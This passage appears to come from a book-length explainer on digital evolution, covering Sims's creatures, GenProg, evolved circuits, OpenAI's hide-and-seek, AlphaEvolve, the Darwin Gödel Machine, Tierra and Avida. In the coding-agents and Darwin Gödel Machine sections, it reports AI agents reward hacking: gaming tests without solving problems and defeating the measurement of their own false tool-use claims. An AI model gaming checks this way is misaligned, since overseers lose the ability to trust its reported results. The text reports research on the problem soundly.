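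The brittleness of ordinary software explains the result better than lack of time does. Lenski's bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve citrate use, and a program that copied itself once a minute would get through that many in about three weeks. Iliopoulos and colleagues note that almost any random change to standard machine code breaks the program. In programming languages designed for evolution experiments, between several percent and tens of percent of random changes leave a program that still works. Malware in the wild copied itself plenty of times, but very few of its accidental variants were useful.

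Malware as a whole did change a great deal. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware to the way grasses, shrubs and trees replace one another on abandoned land. New defences and competition from other malware made some types less successful, and others took their place. The comparison describes the population reasonably well, and selection probably did affect which programs lasted. But the new types came mainly from people, who could study why an earlier program had failed and write a better one.

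## Simulated creatures and players that exploited the rules of their world

Random changes break most ordinary programs, so people who want software to evolve usually design it for that purpose. Most also have a goal, such as a robot that walks or a circuit that recognises a tone, and they write a fitness function to measure progress towards it. The candidates that score best often do not do what the researchers wanted.

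### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred some of the best-known digital creatures in the early 1990s. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and its genes were coded instructions for growing both. Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, describes a procedure that most evolutionary algorithms share:

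1. Create a population of candidates, usually with random genes. Sims used several hundred.
2. Test each candidate and score it with the fitness function. For Sims's creatures, this meant a short trial in simulated water or on simulated land.
3. Delete the candidates with low scores.
4. Copy the survivors' genes to make new candidates, with small random changes. Many programs also combine the genes of two parents.
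5. Test the new population, and repeat the cycle many times.

The experimenter needs to know how to measure swimming ability, but not how to build a good swimmer. The process is a form of selective breeding, because a person wrote the scoring rule.

Selection in such a program can be very strong, and it can spread a trick that nobody wanted just as fast as a useful one. Suppose the computer picks the best 60 of 300 creatures and replaces the whole population with five offspring of each. If a mutation gives one creature a trick that lets it and its descendants outperform all the others, the number of creatures with the trick rises from 1 to 5, 25 and 125, and then to all 300 in the fourth generation.

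### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Lehman and colleagues' survey of surprises in evolutionary programs, published in a journal in 2020, contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 that researchers submitted after a call on mailing lists. The anecdotes fall into four categories. In some, the fitness function did not measure what the researcher wanted. In others, the candidates exploited bugs in a simulator or in hardware. A third group describes legitimate solutions that the researchers had not thought possible. For example, one team searched for ways that a six-legged robot could walk with its feet on the ground for various fractions of the time, and found that it could walk without using its feet at all by flipping over and walking on its elbows. The rest describe unplanned resemblances to living things, such as a soft simulated robot that crawled like an inchworm.

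Sims tried to breed walking creatures, but his scoring method also rewarded falling. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped that limbs or snake-like movements would evolve. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and covered ground by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

Falling over earned a score because a thin tower's midpoint moves sideways by roughly half the tower's height when it tips. A tower ten metres tall moves five metres in the ten seconds, an average of 0.5 metres per second, and each extra metre of height adds another 0.05. Any mutation that makes such a creature slightly taller raises its score at once, whereas walking takes limbs, joints and well-timed movements, and a creature with only some of these may not move forward at all. Sims solved the problem by letting each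 creature settle before the scoring began.

Closing one loophole can leave another open. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy head. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, scoring nearly ten times better without jumping.

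In other cases the score was reasonable but the simulated physics was wrong. Sims's program calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors grew when things moved fast. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors gave them free energy, and they swam unrealistically fast.

### A repaired program that returned nothing

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs bugs in other programs. Its user supplies a set of tests, and the variants of the faulty program that pass more tests leave more offspring. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

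A correct sorting program must output the same numbers it received, in order. The tests covered only the order, presumably because no human programmer would think of throwing the numbers away.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. The others had inherited nothing from that candidate, so a sudden jump in a population's scores does not always mean that the population has evolved.

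GenProg often works as intended. In the cases above, the researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Lehman and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the score and the goal is the most common source of surprise in their field. Another example is the digital organisms that "played dead" when a researcher tested how fast they copied themselves.

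### A circuit that needed disconnected parts

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes how he bred a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which has many small logic cells that a user can reconnect. The evolving circuit could use a block of 10 × 10 cells. A computer set up each candidate circuit on the chip, measured how well it worked, and bred from the best.

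The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal without a clock or any external components (Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). A designer would normally use a clock and count its ticks during each cycle of the signal. A logic cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower signal lasts a thousandth of a second. Without a clock, the cells had to measure an interval on the order of 100,000 times longer than their own delays.

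After 5,000 generations, the circuit could tell the signals apart perfectly. Thompson found that it performed worse when he disabled certain cells, even though they had no chain of connections to the working part of the circuit. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic influence between neighbouring cells. The circuit also relied on peculiarities of that chip and worked only at temperatures like those in the laboratory.

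This circuit performed the task Thompson had set, so it did not cheat. But its score depended only on its performance on one chip in one room, so any physical effect that helped could raise the score, including effects that designers usually avoid because they vary from chip to chip. A simulator that treated the cells as perfect switches could not have produced this circuit, because it would have left out the influence between unconnected cells. Sims's fast swimmers, by contrast, relied on an effect that existed only in the simulator.

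### How common such surprises are

The anecdotes are good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but they cannot show how often. A call for surprising stories attracts few reports of experiments that went as planned, and the organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many runs it took to produce the 90 submissions, so nobody can calculate a rate. The researchers also reported their own surprise, although they are probably the best judges of what they expected.

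Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, because researchers often fix a loophole and publish only the final, successful experiment, so the ordinary scientific literature probably understates how often loopholes occur. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better basis for an estimate.

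### Hide-and-seek

Very similar surprises occur without breeding. In an experiment at OpenAI, simulated players learned hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning, which is training that uses a reward signal. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that changed from game to game. Players could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

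Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of them, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but no part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

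The players started with no knowledge of the game. After each batch of games, the training program adjusted the strengths in their neural network to make actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
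| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last step, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then grabbed the box and rode it to the shelter. A real person cannot slide a crate this way while standing on it, but a player in the simulation could push itself in any direction even when it was not touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it.

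Box surfing was surprising in much the same way as the fast swimmers. In both cases, designers wrote the rules of a simulated world, and an automatic search found behaviour that the rules allowed but the designers had not considered. But Sims's creatures were bred, while the hide-and-seek players were trained by gradient descent. In the main experiments, all the players shared one set of connection strengths, so there was no population of variants that could leave more or fewer copies. Surprising behaviour alone is therefore not a sign of evolution. Both methods favour changes that raise a score, even when the score omits something the designer wanted.

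Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, sometimes game their tests without solving the problem, in a close parallel to GenProg's empty list. Reinforcement learning often rewards these agents for passing tests, and researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduced a set of programming tasks in which reward hacking is easy, and reported clear cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to game its score, even in an environment hardened against such attempts, and that the attempts recurred across problems. Because these studies use a known set of tasks, they can measure how often cheating occurs, which is not possible with the evolutionary anecdotes. However, a rate measured where cheating is easy may not apply elsewhere.

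### Was the game an evolutionary arms race?

Baker and colleagues compare hide-and-seek to arms races in nature, where faster predators favour faster prey, which in turn favour still faster predators. In the game, the hiders gained nothing by locking the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them. Each team's progress created a new problem for the other. The researchers call this an autocurriculum because nobody had to plan the sequence of problems.

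This part of the comparison holds up well. Competition produced the sequence of strategies, and all six appeared even when the researchers gave each player its own network. But competition can keep changing the problem without natural selection. Gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically linked, but in this case no variant spread by leaving more copies than another, and people wrote the reward.

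The researchers also suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because they acknowledge that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that the players would probably not develop any beyond the six. The players had fixed bodies and three kinds of action, whereas animals in an arms race can also evolve new organs.

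The players had also learned rather narrow skills. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared their results with those of networks that had not played hide-and-seek. The experienced players did slightly better on three tasks. On a task that required building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network, even though they had played hundreds of millions of games in a world where hiders built shelters.

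### Language models as a source of mutations

Evolutionary programs have traditionally relied on random mutations, most of which are useless. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is built on this idea. It keeps a population of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to rewrite some of the better ones, then runs and scores the new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the mutations as "not random character flips" but informed changes to the code.

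A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up an important operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus slightly improved the training of the models that supply its own mutations. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported, among other results, that a neural network for planning electricity grids went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to more than 88%.

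AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the long-standing record was 49, reached by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications that works in any number system where numbers can be halved.

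The saving grows with size, because one can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block in the same way, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for a matrix with about a million rows, for which Strassen's method needs (49/48)¹⁰ ≈ 1.23 times as many multiplications. This ratio doesn't measure speed, because additions and moving data also take time.

Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Its results depended heavily on the people using it. When Georgiev and colleagues asked it for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property, its result was much worse than the best known one. After they told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately did much better and eventually came close to the known result.

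AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in some of the mathematicians' scoring programs. For example, a program might check only certain points to see whether a quantity is positive, when it has to be positive everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding the hidden constraints and scores that would lead to valid solutions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with a falsely high score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population.

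*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to coding agents, which modify their own code. The name refers partly to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it use tools. At each step, an outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent's language model analyses records of its performance and proposes a new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

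After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from features such as a better tool for editing files and a process that made several attempts and chose the best. The language models inside the agents did not change.

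The improvements carried over to another model and another test. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The archive also helped, as progress was worse when the researchers always built on the latest agent instead. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored worse than its parent, but its descendants later beat all their predecessors.

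An agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its score. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools, with a maximum score of 2. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the false claims, while another scored the full 2 by defeating the measurement without solving the problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself, but it is still a form of breeding, because people chose the tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. The branching tree in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is not enough to make each branch a species, because the family lines in any of Lenski's flasks also form a branching tree and are not considered separate species.

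The 80 steps are far fewer than the 5,000 generations that Thompson's circuit took, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model finds the cause of a weakness and thinks of a fix, which is the job Turing gave to the experimenter. It can draw on what people have written about programming, so much of the material for the new features existed before the first agent ran. Similarly, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a genuinely new idea.

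## Digital organisms that evolved parasites, complex functions and separate species

In Sims's and Thompson's experiments, an outside program scored each candidate and copied the winners. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted evolution without outside scoring, so he wrote a program that copied itself. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which such programs compete for memory and processor time. A program becomes common in Tierra if it leaves many copies, whatever else it does.

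### How Tierra works

The simulated computer's memory, which Ray called the soup, can hold about 60,000 instructions. The programs take short turns on the processor. When they fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts to delete them. It mostly removes the oldest, but programs that make many errors are deleted sooner.

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives several reasons for using a simulated computer instead of a real one. Evolving code on a real machine might become a constantly changing virus that was hard to eradicate. Ordinary machine code is also so brittle that it might not evolve much. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another part of itself, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the computer searches memory for the nearest match. Ray took this idea from the molecules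 in a cell, which find one another by fitting together, without coordinates.

Each run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. It copies itself in five steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end.
2. It subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
3. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
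5. It releases the copy, which gets a processor of its own, and starts on the next one.

Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave it no other ability. The variation comes from the simulator, which flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copy. At that rate, about one in 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. The simulator also flips bits throughout the soup at a lower rate and occasionally makes an instruction misfire, for example by adding two instead of one.

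All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in Tierra, and nobody scores the programs. But Ray did shape the environment. For example, if every program gets turns of the same length, short programs have an advantage because they need less processor time to copy themselves.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complicated ecology the first time it ran without crashing. "Innovation was the surprising thing," he told the University of Delaware's Messenger.

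### Parasites, and hosts that turned the tables

The ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying procedure with 1100. A single flipped bit can turn the second pattern into the first. The program's search for its own end then stops too early, so it measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those.

The resulting offspring has no copying procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting one another, so they can still read and run each other's code. When the short program searches for a copying procedure, the search continues past its own end into nearby memory. If it finds the procedure of a full-length neighbour, the short program uses it to copy itself. Ray called these programs parasites. They do not damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space and have only 45 instructions to copy.

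Parasites cannot take over completely because they can search only 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. When hosts become scarce, most parasites fail to find one and die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, so there are 400 possible single-bit errors. If one copy in 12 to 31 has an error, a particular error should appear about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes a little over 800 instructions to make, so that error should appear about once in every 4 to 10 million instructions.

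Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could live on them anyway. Other hosts became what Ray called hyper-parasites, which measure their own position and length again after every copy. When a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the parasite's processor also runs the measuring code, which replaces the parasite's position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the host.

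Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a community of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each relied on a neighbour to pass the processor back to it. Finally, programs of 27 instructions appeared between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed between them.

Parasites could also help keep a community diverse. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

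Evolution also made copying more efficient. The shortest program that could reproduce alone had 22 instructions and made a copy in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. In another run, a program evolved that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling, to reduce the time spent checking whether the loop has finished.

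Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, found Tierra's ecology less impressive than it looks. They pointed out that one more single-bit change to the ancestor makes it measure itself again after every copy, which gives it both immunity and the hyper-parasite's trick. Two flipped bits are therefore enough to reproduce what they considered Tierra's most impressive ecological results. They credited most of the rest to the pattern-matching system that Ray had designed.

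They are right that these abilities were close to the ancestor from the start and took no long series of improvements to find. Parasitism is still a good example of emergent behaviour, because Ray wrote a program that copied itself and a rule that let programs read their neighbours' memory, but did not plan for one program to live off another.

### How Avida's organisms evolved a difficult function

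Richard Lenski, who began the *E. coli* experiment, later worked with the computer scientist Charles Ofria and others to test whether random errors and selection can build an ability that needs many parts. They used Avida, a system like Tierra in which each self-copying program has its own simulated processor. For their 2003 paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, they gave these digital organisms extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits.

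The hardest of the nine is EQU, short for "equals". It compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. An organism needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, plus instructions to fetch the inputs, store intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it did not copy itself.

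The reward for a function doubled with each extra NAND the function needed. The two easiest functions each doubled an organism's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied one another, so an organism that performed all nine functions got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written organism with 50 instructions. Fifteen of them copied the organism, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors could replace, insert or delete instructions, at an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. Every run lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations of the original organism. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

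| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants on average, about 21 million against 12 million in the first row. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so random variation alone has almost no chance of producing EQU. When the easier functions were not rewarded, selection did not preserve the pieces that could have been combined into EQU. No single easier function was essential, though. The second row covers every way of leaving one or two of them unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once in each case.

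Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of a successful organism, which is impossible with fossils. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. The organism that first performed it had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for easier functions. The last mutation completed EQU, but earlier selection for other functions had already produced most of the instructions it needed.

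Of the 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 had no effect and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones were minor, but the step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the exact program that resulted. The next mutation gave one of their descendants EQU but removed another function, AND. Under the table of rewards, losing NAND divided its processor time by 2, losing AND divided it by 4, and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, for a fourfold gain over the two steps.

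To test whether the harmful mutation had just happened to precede a very beneficial one, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism lost the ability, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for that route. Among the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of them EQU depended on it. This dependence is a more extreme case of what happened in Lenski's flasks, where earlier mutations made citrate use more likely.

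Lenski and colleagues raise the possible objection that they built useful intermediate steps into the experiment. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is a fair answer for the purpose of testing the theory. The experiment shows that selection can build a complex function when these steps exist, but not how often they exist in nature or in other software.

The rewards also place Avida somewhere between natural selection and breeding. People decided which calculations would earn processor time, much as Lenski decided what to put in the bacteria's medium. But no program picks out the best organisms and copies them. Each organism has to copy itself, and it can gain an advantage by doing so more efficiently, even if it earns no reward for calculations.

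### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

Ofria later found that selection can be hard to prevent. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment he designed to study how organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Organisms that copied themselves faster would have confused the results, so he tried to eliminate them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

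The copying rates stayed level for a while, as Ofria intended, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to respond to those numbers by halting, so they seemed not to copy themselves. In the main environment, where the inputs differed, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but copying rates still went up. Some organisms now performed the rewarded calculations randomly, only some of the time. An organism that performed a calculation half of the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and surviving, and could then benefit from it in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism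 that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator. The comparison fits because an animal that goes limp when attacked need not understand why this works. Ofria's rule deleted mutants only if they copied themselves quickly in the test. Mutants that copied quickly only outside the test, by responding to some difference between the two environments, therefore survived and spread. Organisms can evolve behaviour that defeats a test without any model of the experimenter, if the test differs from ordinary conditions in a way they can detect.

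### Species that live on different resources

In the experiment with EQU, the reward for a function did not shrink when more organisms performed it, so one type that performed every function well could take over a whole population. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) instead gave each of the nine functions its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and which the organisms could use up.

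Rare types then had an advantage. If most of the population lives on one resource, an organism that can use a neglected one finds plenty of it, and its descendants increase until that resource becomes scarce too. Chow and colleagues started each run with an organism that could perform none of the functions, and kept the population at 3,000. When resources were supplied at moderate rates, the population split into several types that coexisted. They found at most six types, and each used more of at least one resource than any other type did.

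When the six types from one run competed without further mutation, the community was stable, and each type could re-establish itself from small numbers. No lasting split occurred when resources were very scarce, because the drawbacks of performing a function then outweighed its benefits. Splits also failed to last when resources were extremely plentiful, because there was enough of the easiest resources for all the organisms, and those that copied themselves fastest outcompeted the rest.

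Chow and colleagues call these types species. Their organisms reproduced asexually, so the test of interbreeding does not apply, and the researchers instead grouped organisms that had a recent common ancestor. The groups also differed in their use of resources, although the grouping method did not consider this. The result closely resembles the two lineages in one of Lenski's flasks that live on glucose and acetate. Calling the digital types species is reasonable if one would also call those bacterial lineages species.

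### Populations whose hybrids did badly

Avida also supports a kind of sexual reproduction, in which two new offspring swap a stretch of their instructions, so researchers can use it to study reproductive isolation, the usual criterion for animal species. In *Ecological and Mutation-Order Speciation in Digital Organisms*, Anderson and Harmon (2014) asked whether two populations become incompatible when they evolve separately, and whether different environments speed this up.

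Researchers first let one population evolve for about 42,000 generations. They then divided samples from it into pairs of 1,000-organism populations and let these evolve for about 850 more generations. In some pairs, the two populations earned rewards for different functions. In others, both moved to the same new environment, or both stayed in the original one.

At the end of each run, the researchers picked 1,000 random pairs of organisms, one from each population, and combined each pair's instructions to make a hybrid. They measured the hybrid's fitness relative to each parent and averaged the two figures. If hybrids are as fit as their parents, only distance separates the populations. Lower hybrid fitness means stronger reproductive isolation.

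With no migration between the two populations, hybrids were about 55% as fit as their parents when the environments had differed, and about 83% as fit when both populations had adapted to the same new environment. Hybrids between populations that had stayed in the original environment were over 99% as fit. Anderson and Harmon cite a yeast experiment in which hybrids between populations from different environments were about 87% as fit as their parents, while hybrids between populations from the same environment were as fit as their parents.

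A hybrid can do badly because it inherits only some of the instructions for its parents' functions. When the two environments had each rewarded two functions, fewer than 10% of hybrids could perform all four. The inherited parts may also interfere with one another. To detect this, the researchers put each parent's contribution into the original ancestor's program by itself. If a contribution worked there but not in the hybrid, something from the other parent must have been blocking it. They found at least one such conflict in about 268 of every 1,000 hybrids between populations from different environments, compared with 77 and 128 for two sets of populations that had shared an environment. Biologists find the same kind of conflict in real hybrids and call it a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility.

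When 1% of offspring migrated at birth to the other population, hybrids between populations in the same environment were over 98% as fit as their parents, because a good mutation in one population soon spread to both. Populations in different environments stayed almost as isolated as they had been without migration. With 10% migration, their isolation depended on how much the environments differed. Hybrids were 97% as fit as their parents when each environment rewarded two functions, but only 74% as fit when each rewarded 34.

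These experiments are the closest that software has come to forming species in the biologist's sense. Reproductive isolation arose as a by-product of adaptation, as biologists think it often does in nature. Nobody rewarded the organisms for producing bad hybrids or wrote the incompatibilities into their programs. The isolation was heritable and was strongest where the environments differed, as it was in the yeast.

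But the two populations were still far from being separate species. A hybrid that is 55% as fit as its parents can still reproduce, and may carry genes from one population to the other. Avida would still combine the instructions of any two organisms that met. Unlike Lake Victoria's cichlids, the organisms could not choose their mates. The researchers also divided the populations themselves, and the hybrids they tested never had to compete.

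In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, one population split by itself into types that coexisted for good, but the organisms reproduced asexually, so they had never interbred. Anderson and Harmon's organisms did reproduce sexually, but the researchers set up the split. A complete digital counterpart of biological speciation would be one sexual population that divides by itself into two that no longer exchange code, even when they live side by side.

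### Why digital worlds seem to run out of novelty

Ray claimed that Tierra showed open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. He reasoned that each new creature is part of the environment of all the others. Hosts make parasites possible, parasites give immune hosts an advantage, and so on, perhaps without end.

Ray's own results give some reason for doubt. When he favoured short programs, the programs in every run eventually stopped shrinking, at 22 instructions in the best case and 27 or 30 in others. In his longest runs, which favoured neither short nor long programs, the typical length stayed in the eighties while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more. It then jumped to between 400 and 800, and he had not seen it leave that range. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions, but a longer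 program does not necessarily do anything new. Channon and Damper later wrote that there had been no new reports of emergent phenomena in Tierra for several years, and that researchers generally expected little more from it unless somebody altered the system.

Avida's limits are more obvious. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the winning lineage was performing all nine rewarded functions long before the run ended, and no other function earned a reward. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, the number of species levelled off. There were only nine resources, and organisms could not eat one another, or live on one another's waste as the acetate eaters in Lenski's flask do.

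Channon and Damper blamed program code for part of the problem. Tierra's patterns were four bits long, so random changes often turned one useful pattern into another. A more complex program would need many more patterns, and longer ones, so useful changes would be much rarer. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) also argue that a fitness function cannot be the source of continuing novelty, because it can select only for what its author specified. Anything further has to come from how the organisms affect one another.

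They built a world called Geb to meet these requirements. Its organisms live on a grid, usually 20 by 20 squares, and each has a neural network that grows according to inherited rules. They can turn, move forward, kill the organism in front or try to reproduce with it. There is no fitness function, and the organisms do not learn during their lives, so any lasting improvement must be inherited. In every early run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to mate and fight at the same time. This works because a newborn usually appears on the far side of the mate, out of the killer's path. Species that could overcome the circling one evolved later. Channon and Damper nevertheless wrote in 2000 that their results fell short of the ultimate goal.

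### Measuring open-ended evolution

Deciding by eye whether the latest organisms in a digital world are really new is rather subjective. In 1998 Mark Bedau, the philosopher who defined weak emergence, worked with Emile Snyder and Norman Packard to propose a set of measurements they called evolutionary activity statistics.

The method gives every component of the system a counter. A component could be a gene, a whole genetic program or, for fossils, a family of species. While the component exists, its counter keeps going up, and when it disappears, its counter drops out of the total. If *aᵢ* is the count for component *i* and *D* is the number of different components present, the average activity is

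*A* = (*a₁* + *a₂* + … + *a_D*) / *D*.

A high count suggests that a component has lasted because it is useful, but it could also have lasted by luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a second version of the world, called a neutral shadow, with the same rates of birth, death and mutation but with chance alone deciding which individuals reproduce. If almost nothing in the shadow reaches a count of 500, for example, a component that passes 500 in the real run has probably lasted because selection favoured it, and it counts as a significant innovation.

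Bedau, Snyder and Packard used these figures to sort evolving systems into three classes. In the lowest, nothing lasts longer than it would by chance. In the middle class, useful innovations keep appearing, but they replace older ones and total activity levels off. In the highest, innovations keep appearing and total activity keeps growing. A world that one program dominates forever does not qualify for the highest class, because nothing new crosses the threshold, and neither does a world where new variants all vanish quickly.

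They put the fossil record in the highest class because the number of families has risen over hundreds of millions of years while many old ones have survived. None of the artificial worlds they tested reached that class. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because nobody can run a neutral shadow of the history of life, and a fossil family is a far broader category than a single genetic program. Recent rocks are also better preserved and more thoroughly studied than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity.

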